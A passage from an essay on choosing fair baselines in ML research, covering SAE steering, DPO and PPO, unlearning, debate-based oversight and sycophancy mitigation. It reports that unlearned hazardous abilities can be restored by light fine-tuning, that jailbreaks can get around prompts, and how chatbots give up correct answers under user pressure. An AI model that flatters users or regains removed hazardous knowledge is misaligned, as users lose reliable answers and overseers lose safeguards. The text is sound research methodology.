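| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
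| Word counts | Not tested | 0.914 |

Prompting was best at steering, followed by fine-tuning. SAE steering averaged 0.165. Since the lowest possible score above zero is 1, at least five in six SAE-steered answers scored zero on at least one of the three criteria. Wu and colleagues plainly reported that their own method, ReFT-r1, also lost to prompting.

In detection, the SAE did far worse than even a classifier that only counts words when its feature was chosen by label. But when Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose the feature, as the other supervised methods could, the SAE's AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Most of its deficit in detection therefore came from picking the wrong feature. The word-counting classifier's high score also suggests that the task was fairly easy, since the language model that wrote the texts tended to use telltale words.

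Choosing features this way didn't improve steering. The linear probe was nearly the best at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering. A direction that detects a concept doesn't necessarily make the model write about it, so a strong result on one task doesn't remove the need for a baseline on the other.

### The case for better-chosen features

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels were partly to blame for the SAE scores. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, proposed a way to find features that steer well. They noticed that some features mainly respond to words in the input, while others mainly change what the model writes. For example, when they amplified a feature that responds to the word "primary", the model just repeated "school".

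Their test, which needs no labelled examples, amplifies a feature while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience," and measures whether the words associated with that feature become more likely. On one layer of the larger Gemma model, keeping only features that did well on this test gave a steering score of 0.546, compared with 0.191 for SAEs in AxBench. On another layer, the score was 0.470, compared with 0.140. LoRA had scored about 0.6 on both layers and prompting about 1.07.

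The filter accounts for only part of the improvement over AxBench. Arad and colleagues' own SAE runs scored 0.293 and 0.387 without it, so about three-quarters of the improvement on the second layer came from something else, perhaps a different way of applying the features. The filtered averages also seem to cover only the concepts whose features passed the filter, whereas the LoRA and prompting scores came from AxBench and covered all 500 concepts.

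Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, went further and replaced the labels. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions with topics such as "baseball". They matched each SAE feature to the tag that best fit the posts in which the feature was active. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, applied Arad and colleagues' test, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

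With these features, SAE steering on several forums scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench, or three to four times AxBench's SAE scores. The result held on a layer that wasn't used to develop the method. This is good evidence that AxBench understated what well-chosen SAE features can do.

But the two sides had received different help.

| Method | Labelled data | Tuning | Concepts tested |
|---|---|---|---|
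| Prompting (Wu and colleagues) | None | None, one prompt written by a language model | 500 per layer |
| LoRA (Wu and colleagues) | 72 example answers per concept | Training settings | 500 per layer |
| SAE (Wu and colleagues) | None | Best of 14 strengths, chosen on 5 requests | 500 per layer |
| SAE (Jørgensen and Hansen) | Tagged forum posts, at least 50 per tag | Best of 20 strengths, chosen on about 15 requests | The 50 best matches per forum |

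The SAEs in the reply had labelled data, so the result doesn't show that SAEs can steer without it, which was their original appeal. Their task was also easier. AxBench started with a concept and required the SAE to produce it, while Jørgensen and Hansen started with the features that most clearly matched a concept. A user who wants a concept outside those 50 may find no good feature for it.

The comparison with LoRA has a further weakness, because Jørgensen and Hansen copied LoRA's score from AxBench and didn't rerun it with the new labels. When they reran prompting with those labels, its score also rose clearly, possibly because a tag like "baseball" is easier to understand than an automatic description of a feature. LoRA might have improved for the same reason. Until someone trains LoRA on the new labels, we don't know whether SAEs have caught up with it.

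The two papers also give different accounts of how AxBench tuned its SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen write that it used one steering strength for all features, and they present separate strengths as an improvement. Wu and colleagues write that they chose the strength separately for every concept. If so, Jørgensen and Hansen's only new step was using more requests to choose each strength.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the new scores did not rise only because the judge found simple tags easier to recognise. The gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed on the score for including the concept, the only score that depends on the label. If easier labels had helped every method equally, that gap should have remained. Their SAEs still scored lower overall than prompting, so the remaining deficit must come mostly from less fluent or less relevant answers. They describe steering with features as "controlled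 damage" to the model and consider it less useful in production.

SAE steering is still improving. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2025) reports that a different way of selecting features raised average scores on all three models tested, with the smallest relative gain on the largest model. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that steering with more of the top-ranked features can make the results worse, and that one concept is sometimes split across several similar features, so its method merges a feature with its neighbours. A team that wants to beat SAEs in 2026 shouldn't use AxBench's 0.165 as its baseline.

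### Is prompting a fair rival?

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers trained the model to follow instructions. They used a lot of data and computation for that training, and none to make the model respond well to altered activations. The scores fit this explanation. Prompting scored about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.07 on the larger one, while the score for SAE steering hardly changed.

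The comparison is still fair for someone who wants a chatbot to write about baseball. The instruction training is already done, and AxBench applied SAE steering to the same instruction-trained models. The user can write a prompt in a minute and doesn't need access to the model's activations. Leaving out prompting because it's too good would be like leaving out a numerical solver because engineers had spent decades improving it. Jørgensen and Hansen accept that the comparison matters for most practical uses.

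The case for SAEs is stronger if the question is whether their features correspond to concepts the model uses. Prompting can't test this, however well it steers, because a prompt doesn't identify anything inside the model. If turning up a supposed baseball feature makes the model write about baseball, that is evidence the label is right, even if a prompt would have produced a better article. The relevant baselines for this claim are other directions in the activations, including random ones.

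Prompting may also be a poor choice for some practical tasks. Wu and colleagues mention that jailbreaks can get around it, and a model of images or brain recordings may not accept written instructions. But a paper that recommends SAEs for resisting jailbreaks should test them on jailbreaks, against baselines that include a careful prompt and fine-tuning, because AxBench's ordinary requests can't show that SAEs resist jailbreaks better.

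### SAEs with random parts

Many SAE papers measure quality indirectly, such as by how well the SAE reconstructs activations or how easily a language model can describe its features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how high an SAE could score without learning its features properly. They froze one half of the SAE at random values and trained only the rest. In a milder version, they let the decoder's directions move but kept them near their random starting points.

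These results are for one SAE design on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single feature, and guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

| Version | Activations rebuilt (1 is perfect) | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
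| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing column casts doubt on that measure. A decoder that learned nothing scored 0.69, and full training raised the score only to 0.72. With about 74,000 features in this SAE, some will match a concept by luck. Anyone who reports 0.72 as evidence of meaningful features should also report the 0.69.

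Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say in their abstract that the random versions match fully trained SAEs. They compare the trained SAE with whichever random version did best on each measure, and no single version matched it on both probing and editing. Their appendix reports 30 statistical comparisons for each measure. The trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 for probing, 20 for editing and all 30 for rebuilding activations, even with only three training runs per version. On a later layer of the same model, the best random version scored five to eight points lower than the trained SAE in probing.

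The version that tied on editing was also less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can stay within that limit and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any concept unrelated to its starting point. With the decoder completely frozen, the editing score fell to 0.55. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

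### Tests where the right features are known

In a real model, nobody knows which features an SAE should find. If it fails, the cause could be the SAE itself, the labels, or a concept the model doesn't represent in a simple way. Researchers can remove this uncertainty by making artificial activations from features they chose.

Korznikov and colleagues tested four sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs on activations with 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Each design accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all common. The fourth found 43%. Good reconstruction was therefore poor evidence that an SAE had found the right features.

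*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test. It includes 16,384 features, some of which tend to occur together and some of which depend on others, as "golden retriever" depends on "dog". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used F1 to measure how well SAE features detected the true ones. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of occurrences that are detected. The best SAE design reached about 0.88, while logistic regression trained on the correct labels averaged 0.974.

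Logistic regression is a ceiling here rather than a competing method, because it was trained on labels for every feature and the SAEs had none. The two averages also cover different sets of features. Still, the logistic regression result shows that the information was there to find. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately gave their SAEs only 4,096 features, since SAEs for real models are also too small to hold every concept. A larger SAE might do better on the artificial data, but that wouldn't solve the problem on a real model.

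The SAEs made mistakes even though every concept in the artificial data was a simple direction. This weakens the defence that SAEs fail on real models only because concepts there aren't simple directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso caution that real models may have properties nobody has thought to imitate in artificial data, so the size of the gap may not carry over to them.

### Finding concepts nobody asked for

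In all the probing and steering tests, researchers chose the concept in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that such tests are the wrong place to look for an advantage from SAEs. A probe can use all the information in the activations, while an SAE keeps only part of it, and prompting a chatbot is usually enough to make it write about a concept. But researchers can't use a probe or a prompt until they know which concept they want.

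SAEs can help when the goal is to discover which concepts are involved. Peng and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know what makes people click on a headline. She can encode thousands of headlines, find the features that best predict clicks and read their labels. She may find that surprise matters, which she might not have guessed even though she knows the concept. They also point to work that used SAE-like methods to trace which concepts a model represents while adding numbers or planning a line of poetry.

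This is a fair objection to treating the negative results as a verdict on everything SAEs do, but using them for discovery still requires baselines, as the studies of probing show. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that seemed to recognise ungrammatical sentences in a well-known grammar dataset. It often disagreed with the dataset's labels, and when three language models checked 1,000 sentences, their majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. The SAE appeared to have exposed a serious flaw in the dataset, but ordinary logistic regression also flagged many mislabelled sentences.

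In another dataset, the task was to tell AI-written text from human text, and one of the most useful SAE features responded mainly to full stops. The AI texts usually ended with a full stop and the human texts often ended with a space. Kantamneni and colleagues later found the same flaw without an SAE. They ran the logistic regression probe over millions of tokens of other text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation.

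SAEs still had some advantages. Kantamneni and Engels found them considerably easier to use because a public website already had labels for the features. They also think their alternative would miss a flaw that was only the second or third strongest signal in the data, since a single probe blends its signals while an SAE lists them separately. They suggest a benchmark in which people have to do a lot of this kind of investigation in a short time. The baselines could include their logistic regression method and a language model that reads samples of the data and proposes explanations.

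## What happened when training methods met stronger baselines?

Early research on AI feedback compared methods whose training data came from models of unequal strength. In 2023, many teams building open chatbots fine-tuned a model on answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, then ran preference optimisation with judgments from GPT-4, its much stronger successor. The second step brought clear improvements, which the teams credited to AI feedback, but it was also the only step that used GPT-4. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether supervised fine-tuning alone would have done as well with answers from GPT-4.

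### The stronger model behind AI feedback

Sharma and colleagues gave every method the same instructions, which came from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They ran the usual pipeline like this:

1. Fine-tune a model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the instructions.
2. For each remaining instruction, pair GPT-3.5's answer with one from the fine-tuned model, and ask GPT-4 which is better.
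3. Train the model on those judgments with DPO.

The baseline was SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the instructions. The pipeline used only 10% of the instructions for SFT because adding more had barely helped in a trial run. This left most of them for feedback.

A model's score was the share of 805 test instructions on which GPT-4 preferred its answer to that of an older OpenAI model. This favoured the feedback pipeline, which had trained its model to satisfy the same judge, given the same written prompt.

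AI feedback improved on SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, in some cases by more than ten percentage points. But SFT on GPT-4's answers matched or beat the whole pipeline for every model tested. The result was similar when Anthropic's Claude replaced GPT-4. When Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4's answers in the pipeline as well, the feedback step added little or nothing.

"Little or nothing" allows for a small gain. Where Sharma and colleagues report error estimates, the standard errors are about 1.7 points, so a gap of less than five points between two models could be noise.

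The likely explanation is that GPT-4 had only poor options to choose from. In the usual pipeline it picked between GPT-3.5's answer and the student's, so the student was never trained on an answer as good as GPT-4's own. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this by simulating 100 possible answers, with the teacher's ranking around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Copying the teacher worked better than learning from accurate judgments of the student's answers, because the student rarely produced anything good enough to reinforce. Feedback could have worked better if some of the student's answers had ranked above the teacher's.

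The benefit also depended on which model received the training. Llama 7B gained little from feedback and scored 45.0%. When it learned from judgments of answers written by Mistral 7B, a better model, it still scored only 47.6%. Mistral scored 71.1% when trained on judgments of its own answers and 68.5% when trained on judgments of Llama's.

Sharma and colleagues limit their claim to AI feedback that copies the human-feedback pipeline but replaces the people with an AI. They warn against applying it to human feedback, whose advantage over SFT they consider well documented. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an excellent one, but for a language model, reading two long answers may take more work than writing one. The test measured how well models follow instructions, so it doesn't show whether AI feedback makes them refuse dangerous requests more reliably.

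Later reports suggest that preference training can help without a stronger teacher. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes AI feedback that beat SFT even though the judging model was no larger than the one being trained. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, marked the former as preferred, and used the pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT. The trained model's average score on eleven tests rose by 5.2 points with SimPO, and by about a point more with DPO. A smaller model can still be better at some tasks, so this result doesn't completely rule out a teacher effect, but the gain can't have come from GPT-4-level answers.

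### DPO against a well-tuned PPO

Sharma and colleagues used DPO for all their preference training. By then DPO had produced many of the best academic results, although the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude had used PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) suspected academics had been running PPO badly.

They also identified a weakness in DPO. Suppose a model can give three answers, and the training data contain one judgment, that answer 1 is better than answer 2. If the starting model gives those two answers equal probability, DPO minimises

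loss = log(1 + (b/a)^β)

where a and b are the new probabilities of answers 1 and 2, and β is a positive setting. The loss is lowest when b = 0, whatever the value of a. A model that gives answer 1 a probability of 0.1 and answer 3 a probability of 0.9 therefore has a perfect loss, even though nobody ever said that answer 3 was any good. PPO also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. If the starting model never gives answer 3, that penalty rules it out.

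DPO can perform well, but its results depend heavily on how the data is prepared. Xu and colleagues trained a chatbot to put safety before helpfulness. With PPO, 99.5% of its replies were safe, compared with only 55.4% with DPO from the same starting model. Fine-tuning on safe replies before DPO raised this to 71.8%, and removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both unsafe raised it to 95.8%. Several rounds of DPO on fresh answers ranked by a reward model raised it to 99.9%, but PPO's replies were still more helpful.

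PPO needed just as much care. The table shows how often a 34-billion-parameter model solved introductory programming problems in at least one of five attempts.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% |
| DPO on the model's own answers | 34.2% |
| PPO with small batches | 18.0% |
| PPO, also rescaling the reward signal | 38.1% |
| PPO, also using large batches | 42.3% |
| PPO, also updating the reference model slowly | 44.4% |

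Xu and colleagues found that DPO scored 16 points higher than the ordinary version of PPO, but after they made three changes to PPO, it scored 10 points higher than DPO.

SFT is the most useful baseline in the table, beating DPO and coming within six points of the best PPO result. With a 7-billion-parameter model, SFT solved 30.0% of these problems and PPO solved 29.4%. Xu and colleagues say in their abstract that PPO can surpass other alignment methods "in all cases", but the 7-billion-parameter result is an exception if SFT counts as an alignment method.

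Ivison and colleagues compared the two algorithms more broadly in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024). According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), they found that better preference data improved results by up to 8%, while switching from DPO to PPO improved them by up to 2.5%.

### Twenty versions of DPO

Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to DPO. SimPO, for example, drops the frozen copy of the starting model and adjusts for the length of each answer. ORPO adds a preference term to SFT, so that SFT and preference training happen in one round. Researchers tested these methods on different models and data, so the published scores are hard to compare.

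Two recent studies ran many algorithms themselves. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms in about 3,500 runs, though at a single model size. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared algorithms at several model sizes and ran them in one codebase with the same data and optimizer.

Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 of its variants, five times each, and tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. After correcting for 19 comparisons, Li found no variant significantly better than DPO. SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. Li concludes that researchers gain almost nothing by modifying DPO's training objective.

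The experiment was too small to reliably detect a real improvement of two or three points over DPO. ORPO averaged 4.1 points more than DPO, and even that difference was not statistically significant. Li writes that five runs give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, which can't be right if a four-point difference wasn't enough. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt any paper that reports a two-point gain over DPO from one run.

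SimPO's poor score may also reflect its settings more than the algorithm. Li used what the study describes as each method's published defaults and didn't tune the variants separately. For SimPO, the listed value of β, which controls the strength of the preference signal, is 0.1. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* tried values from 2 to 10, roughly the range SimPO's inventors had explored, so even its smallest value was 20 times Li's.

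With a 7-billion-parameter model, the ranking reversed.

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

SimPO's lead over SFT at the larger size came mostly from formatting, because the marking scheme accepted only answers written in a particular form. Under looser marking, SFT would have gained 3.9 points, reaching about 80.3%, and SimPO would have lost 4.9, falling to about 80.9%. For a user who can read an answer in any format, SimPO's lead would shrink from 9.4 points to 0.6.

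The differences also nearly disappeared on other tests. At 1.5 billion parameters, five methods that were up to 19 points apart on GSM8K scored within 0.54 points of each other on a harder maths test. None of these tests measures honesty or safety, so the rankings are a poor guide to which algorithm would best reduce sycophancy or deception.

Even software can change the result, which is one more reason to rerun a baseline instead of copying its score. Li discovered that a fault in the training code had fed the examples to supposedly independent runs in the same order, which made many of the runs identical. Li fixed the fault and repeated the main comparisons. Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026), who built a toolkit for comparing alignment methods, describe a popular library that speeds up training by altering code that other libraries share. As a result, two runs with identical settings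 can train differently if their scripts load the libraries in a different order.

### Did ORPO fail, or did its settings?

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three small models with six algorithms to study how each algorithm changes a model's internal activations. They also had a language model rate the trained models' replies on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten.

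| Model | Untreated | ORPO | Range for the other five algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.33 | 2.12 | 6.23–6.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.35 | 5.41 | 7.28–7.39 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.59–4.94 |

A score of 2.12 means that Llama had practically stopped giving useful answers. A reader who saw only that row might conclude that ORPO is a terrible algorithm that any new method should beat easily.

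Another possible explanation is the learning rate. Sinha and colleagues trained with ORPO at 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the rate they used for DPO, SimPO and KTO (another preference algorithm). Each update used 32 examples for all four algorithms, so a difference in batch size didn't offset the higher rate. They list one rate per algorithm and report no search for a better one.

A higher learning rate isn't unreasonable for ORPO, which also has to do the work of SFT. The rate is also still low for LoRA, the technique they used, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Learning rate alone may not explain such a complete collapse. Another possible cause is a mistake in how the code formatted the conversations.

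Other evidence also suggests that the algorithm itself wasn't the cause. ORPO barely changed SmolLM's score, and it had the highest average of Li's 20 methods. That result shows that ORPO doesn't generally ruin models, though it doesn't show what ORPO should have scored on Llama, because Li used a different model, test and learning rate. The collapse probably came from the settings or the code, perhaps combined with something particular to Llama.

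Sinha and colleagues could settle this with a few more runs, training Llama with ORPO at the lower learning rate and with DPO at the higher one. If ORPO recovers and DPO collapses, the learning rate is the cause. If ORPO still scores about 2 at every sensible rate, and its code passes a check on another model, the algorithm is the more likely cause.

The answer also matters for their main findings. They report that ORPO weakens the internal features related to people's preferences in Llama and Qwen, and they treat this as characteristic of ORPO. The same weakening may instead occur in any model that training has broken. Xu and colleagues reported a similar case, where DPO scored 0% on a set of competitive programming problems and the model wrote meaningless code. Researchers who get a score like that should check their settings before using it as a baseline.

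The untreated models are harder to beat here because they had already had instruction training, which left less to gain. The largest improvement across all 18 combinations of model and algorithm was 0.29 points, which could easily be noise with only 80 rated replies per model.

### Can a prompt replace alignment training?

In 2023, researchers at Meta proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment mostly teaches it a style. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model, LIMA, on 1,000 example answers and reported that people judged its replies as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time.

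A forum post, *MetaAI*, objected that this figure combines wins with ties. LIMA won 18% of the comparisons and lost 57%. The post also criticised the safety test, in which LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. Meta's researchers hadn't given those prompts to any other model, so nobody could tell whether 80% was good. One commenter thought the critique was overstated, because it was hard to come anywhere near GPT-4, then the best model available.

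Lin, Ravichander and colleagues went further in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) and did no alignment training. They prompted pretrained models with a short set of instructions and three carefully written example answers. On their own test of about 1,000 instructions, the stronger pretrained models prompted this way did as well as versions trained with SFT or human feedback, and sometimes better. The researchers also compared the words that pretrained and aligned models would choose at each point in a reply. The choices usually matched, and most of the differences were in style, such as greetings and safety warnings.

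In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested Lin and colleagues' prompt on more established benchmarks. It generally did worse than instruction fine-tuning, particularly with more capable pretrained models. Adding more examples helped but didn't close the gap. The prompt is therefore a strong baseline for alignment training, but not a full replacement for it.

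The comparison also leaves out prompting the aligned model, which most users would try. A prompted pretrained model therefore has to compete with an aligned model that is also prompted.

Training can also do things that a prompt can't. A prompt takes up space in every conversation, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can delete it. A prompt can also draw out only what the model can already do, while reinforcement learning can reward solutions that nobody knew how to write as examples. These advantages matter only if a paper's claim depends on them, so a paper that reports more polite replies to ordinary questions should include a prompt like Lin and colleagues' among its baselines.

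### Filters as rivals to unlearning

Unlearning methods are supposed to make a model lose particular knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, without retraining it from scratch. Researchers usually fine-tune the model, then check that it fails questions on that topic and still answers other questions correctly.

A model can pass an unlearning benchmark without forgetting anything. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) told the model not to discuss the topic it was meant to forget, or filtered its inputs or outputs. These simple measures did about as well as fine-tuning on several common unlearning benchmarks. The researchers recommend them as baselines, without claiming that filters solve the problem, and want tests that can tell a filter from real unlearning.

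The filter may be the better choice for a company that runs a model on its own servers and only wants it to avoid a topic, because a filter is cheap and the company can change it without retraining the model. But a filter gives no protection once the weights are public, because users can run the model without it. It also leaves the knowledge in the model, which is a problem if a law or contract requires removing it.

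Fine-tuning has an advantage in those cases only if it removes the knowledge, and often it doesn't. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) recovered most of the hazardous abilities of a model treated with a leading unlearning method by fine-tuning it on ten unrelated examples. An unlearning paper that claims more than a filter can offer therefore needs to include a test against someone who can change the model's weights. A filter would automatically fail that test, so the baselines should be other methods that change the weights.

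### Debate depends on who else advises the judge

Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two models argue for different answers, and a less capable judge, either a person or another model, picks one. Each debater is meant to expose the other's errors. Researchers can also train the debaters, using the judge's decision as the reward.

Many experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. Researchers often choose that answer at random, so with two options the model argues for the wrong one half the time. A judge who always believes the model will be right 50% of the time, no matter how much the model knows. If the model chooses its own answer and is right 90% of the time, the same judge will be right 90% of the time. Debate with 75% accuracy would beat the first version of consultancy by 25 points and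 lose to the second by 15.

In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared debate with consultancy and with a judge answering alone. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers randomly assigned the answer the consultant argued for. Debate also did clearly better than the judge alone on reading tasks where only the debaters could see the text. Results against the judge alone were mixed on tasks such as maths and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

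When the models could choose which answer to defend, judges were less likely to accept a wrong answer after a debate than after hearing one adviser. Letting the models choose makes the comparison more realistic, since a real AI adviser would normally recommend the answer it favoured.

An earlier study, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024), reported larger benefits. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 60% without them. But these judges couldn't read the story that the questions were about, so the 28-point gain includes the value of hearing any quotations from it at all. The result is strong evidence that debate can pass on hidden information, but it doesn't show how much debate would help a judge who can see everything and still finds the problem too hard.

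*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that judges became more accurate when models had trained to win debates, but found no such improvement when models had trained to persuade a judge without an opponent. This supports the idea that an opponent keeps persuasion useful, at least on the long reading task in the paper. Comparing debate with two advisers who argue for different answers but can't respond to each other would test whether the replies matter or whether hearing both sides is enough.

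### Gains that held up

Reinforcement learning kept a clear advantage on some tasks where a computer can check the answers. On the competitive programming problems where DPO scored zero, Xu and colleagues' 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% after SFT and 22.4% after PPO. They point out that the PPO result also beats the 16.4% reached by AlphaCode, an earlier DeepMind system. The seven-point gain over SFT is better evidence for PPO, because the SFT and PPO versions started from the same model and AlphaCode started from a different one.

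In Li's study, a form of reinforcement learning reached 58.0% on GSM8K with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 54.4% for SFT. Repeated runs varied by only about 0.6 points, so the difference is unlikely to be noise. However, training with reinforcement learning took about six times as long and gave no advantage on the harder maths test.

The most encouraging safety result comes from filtering pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text about biological threats from the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models then resisted learning this material through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, more than ten times as much as existing methods applied after pretraining could withstand. The filtering didn't noticeably reduce the models' other abilities. It doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information in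 its prompt, so a developer who runs the model as a service would still want an ordinary filter at deployment.

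## How should a researcher choose the strongest honest baseline?

Suppose the sycophancy team from the earlier examples starts from an open chatbot with 8 billion parameters and has 10,000 example conversations for training. It has tried 20 versions of its new method, including those it ran while fixing bugs, and now wants to know whether anybody should use the method.

### Start with the claim and the user

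*Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025) lists "our method is better" as a pitfall. The paper presents guidelines from COSEAL, a research network that studies how to choose and tune algorithms automatically. According to the guidelines, "better" is too vague to test, so a team should specify where, how and why its method works.

Naming the intended user also helps a researcher choose baselines, because different users have different alternatives. A developer who has a model's weights can retrain it, while a company that rents a model over the internet may only be able to change the prompt. The sycophancy team might claim that, for a developer who can fine-tune an open chatbot and has 10,000 example conversations, the new method makes the chatbot abandon fewer correct answers than any existing method does at the same cost per reply.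 A single existing method that scored better under those conditions would refute the claim.

The claim also needs a second measure, because a chatbot can become less sycophantic by ignoring people. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) separately measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user merely insists and how often it corrects a wrong answer when it receives evidence. They used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, the model gave in 32.9 points less often, which would have looked like a large success on its own, but it also corrected itself about 50 points less often.

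A prompt that reduces sycophancy can also make a model less warm. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) tested eight widely used models with a simulated user who pressured them over several turns, and scored sycophancy separately from failures to acknowledge the user's feelings. A system prompt that put accuracy first cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures from 64.4% to 7.4% but raised its acknowledgement failures from 5.5% to 41.8%. The team should choose its second measures before seeing any results, or it will be tempted to drop whichever one makes its method look bad.

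### List rivals by the job they do

Suppose a team trains a chatbot not to abandon correct answers under pressure. If the team looks for baselines only among other training methods, it will miss most of the ways to get the same result. A safer search covers every point where someone could intervene: the training data, the weights, the activations, the prompt, and the choice among several replies.

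A prompt is the first baseline to try because it takes little work and can be very strong. The accuracy prompt cut GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy failures from 27.4% to 3.1%. A prompt that Pulipaka and colleagues wrote to protect both accuracy and warmth cut them to 8.2% without making the replies colder.

One hasty prompt isn't a fair test, though. *SWAY* (2026) reports that an explicit instruction against sycophancy sometimes backfired. It made Llama agree with users more and two Claude models disagree with them more. A prompt that led the models through counterfactual reasoning brought the study's sycophancy measure close to zero in most cases, but made outputs longer. A team that had tried only the plain instruction could have concluded that prompting doesn't work.

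*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) compares its steering method with a system prompt that tells the model to "stay truthful", but I expect a competent user would write a better prompt.

*Beacon* (2025) takes a more thorough approach. It sorts a model's failures by kind, then writes an instruction against the most common kind. One example instruction tells the model to ignore all user sentiment. A model given that instruction would probably do badly on a test of warmth, so the second measures have to apply to prompts too.

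Some baselines are very simple. One asks the model the original question again in a new conversation, without the user's objection, and returns that answer. This would rarely give in to pressure, but it would also ignore any good evidence in the objection. A less crude baseline generates eight replies to the full conversation and returns the most common answer.

Changing the training data may be a competitive baseline. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the sycophancy in OLMo 3, an open model, to its direct preference optimization (DPO) stage, where the rate more than doubled. In that stage, one model writes the preferred answers and another writes the rejected ones. Across 15 models trained on answers from different pairs of writer models, the ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates strongly predicted how sycophantic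 the trained model became. A developer who runs this stage could therefore try different writer models before adopting a new method. Filtering the data looks less promising. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), removing 30,000 pairs with the help of a sycophancy probe reduced sycophancy only slightly. Neither option is practical for a developer who downloads a finished chatbot.

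Published training methods are easier to find. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) uses two as baselines: fine-tuning on synthetic conversations with randomised user opinions, and "pinpoint tuning", which trains only the 48 attention heads that most influence sycophancy. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning with a five-part reward that includes resistance to pressure and factual correctness. Consistency training also belongs on the list.

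The strongest baseline may come from a paper without "sycophancy" in its title. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers steered models towards general traits such as doubt and scrutiny. This reduced sycophancy 68–98% as much as steering with a direction made specifically for sycophancy, and it preserved accuracy when the user was right. To find such baselines, the team can search for a description of the problem, such as "model changes correct answer after misleading context", instead of the word "sycophancy". It can also look through papers that cite the benchmarks it plans to use.

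Finally, competing methods can be combined. In the earlier example, plain SFT with the careful prompt scored 80, so a team that tests the two only separately will choose too weak a baseline.

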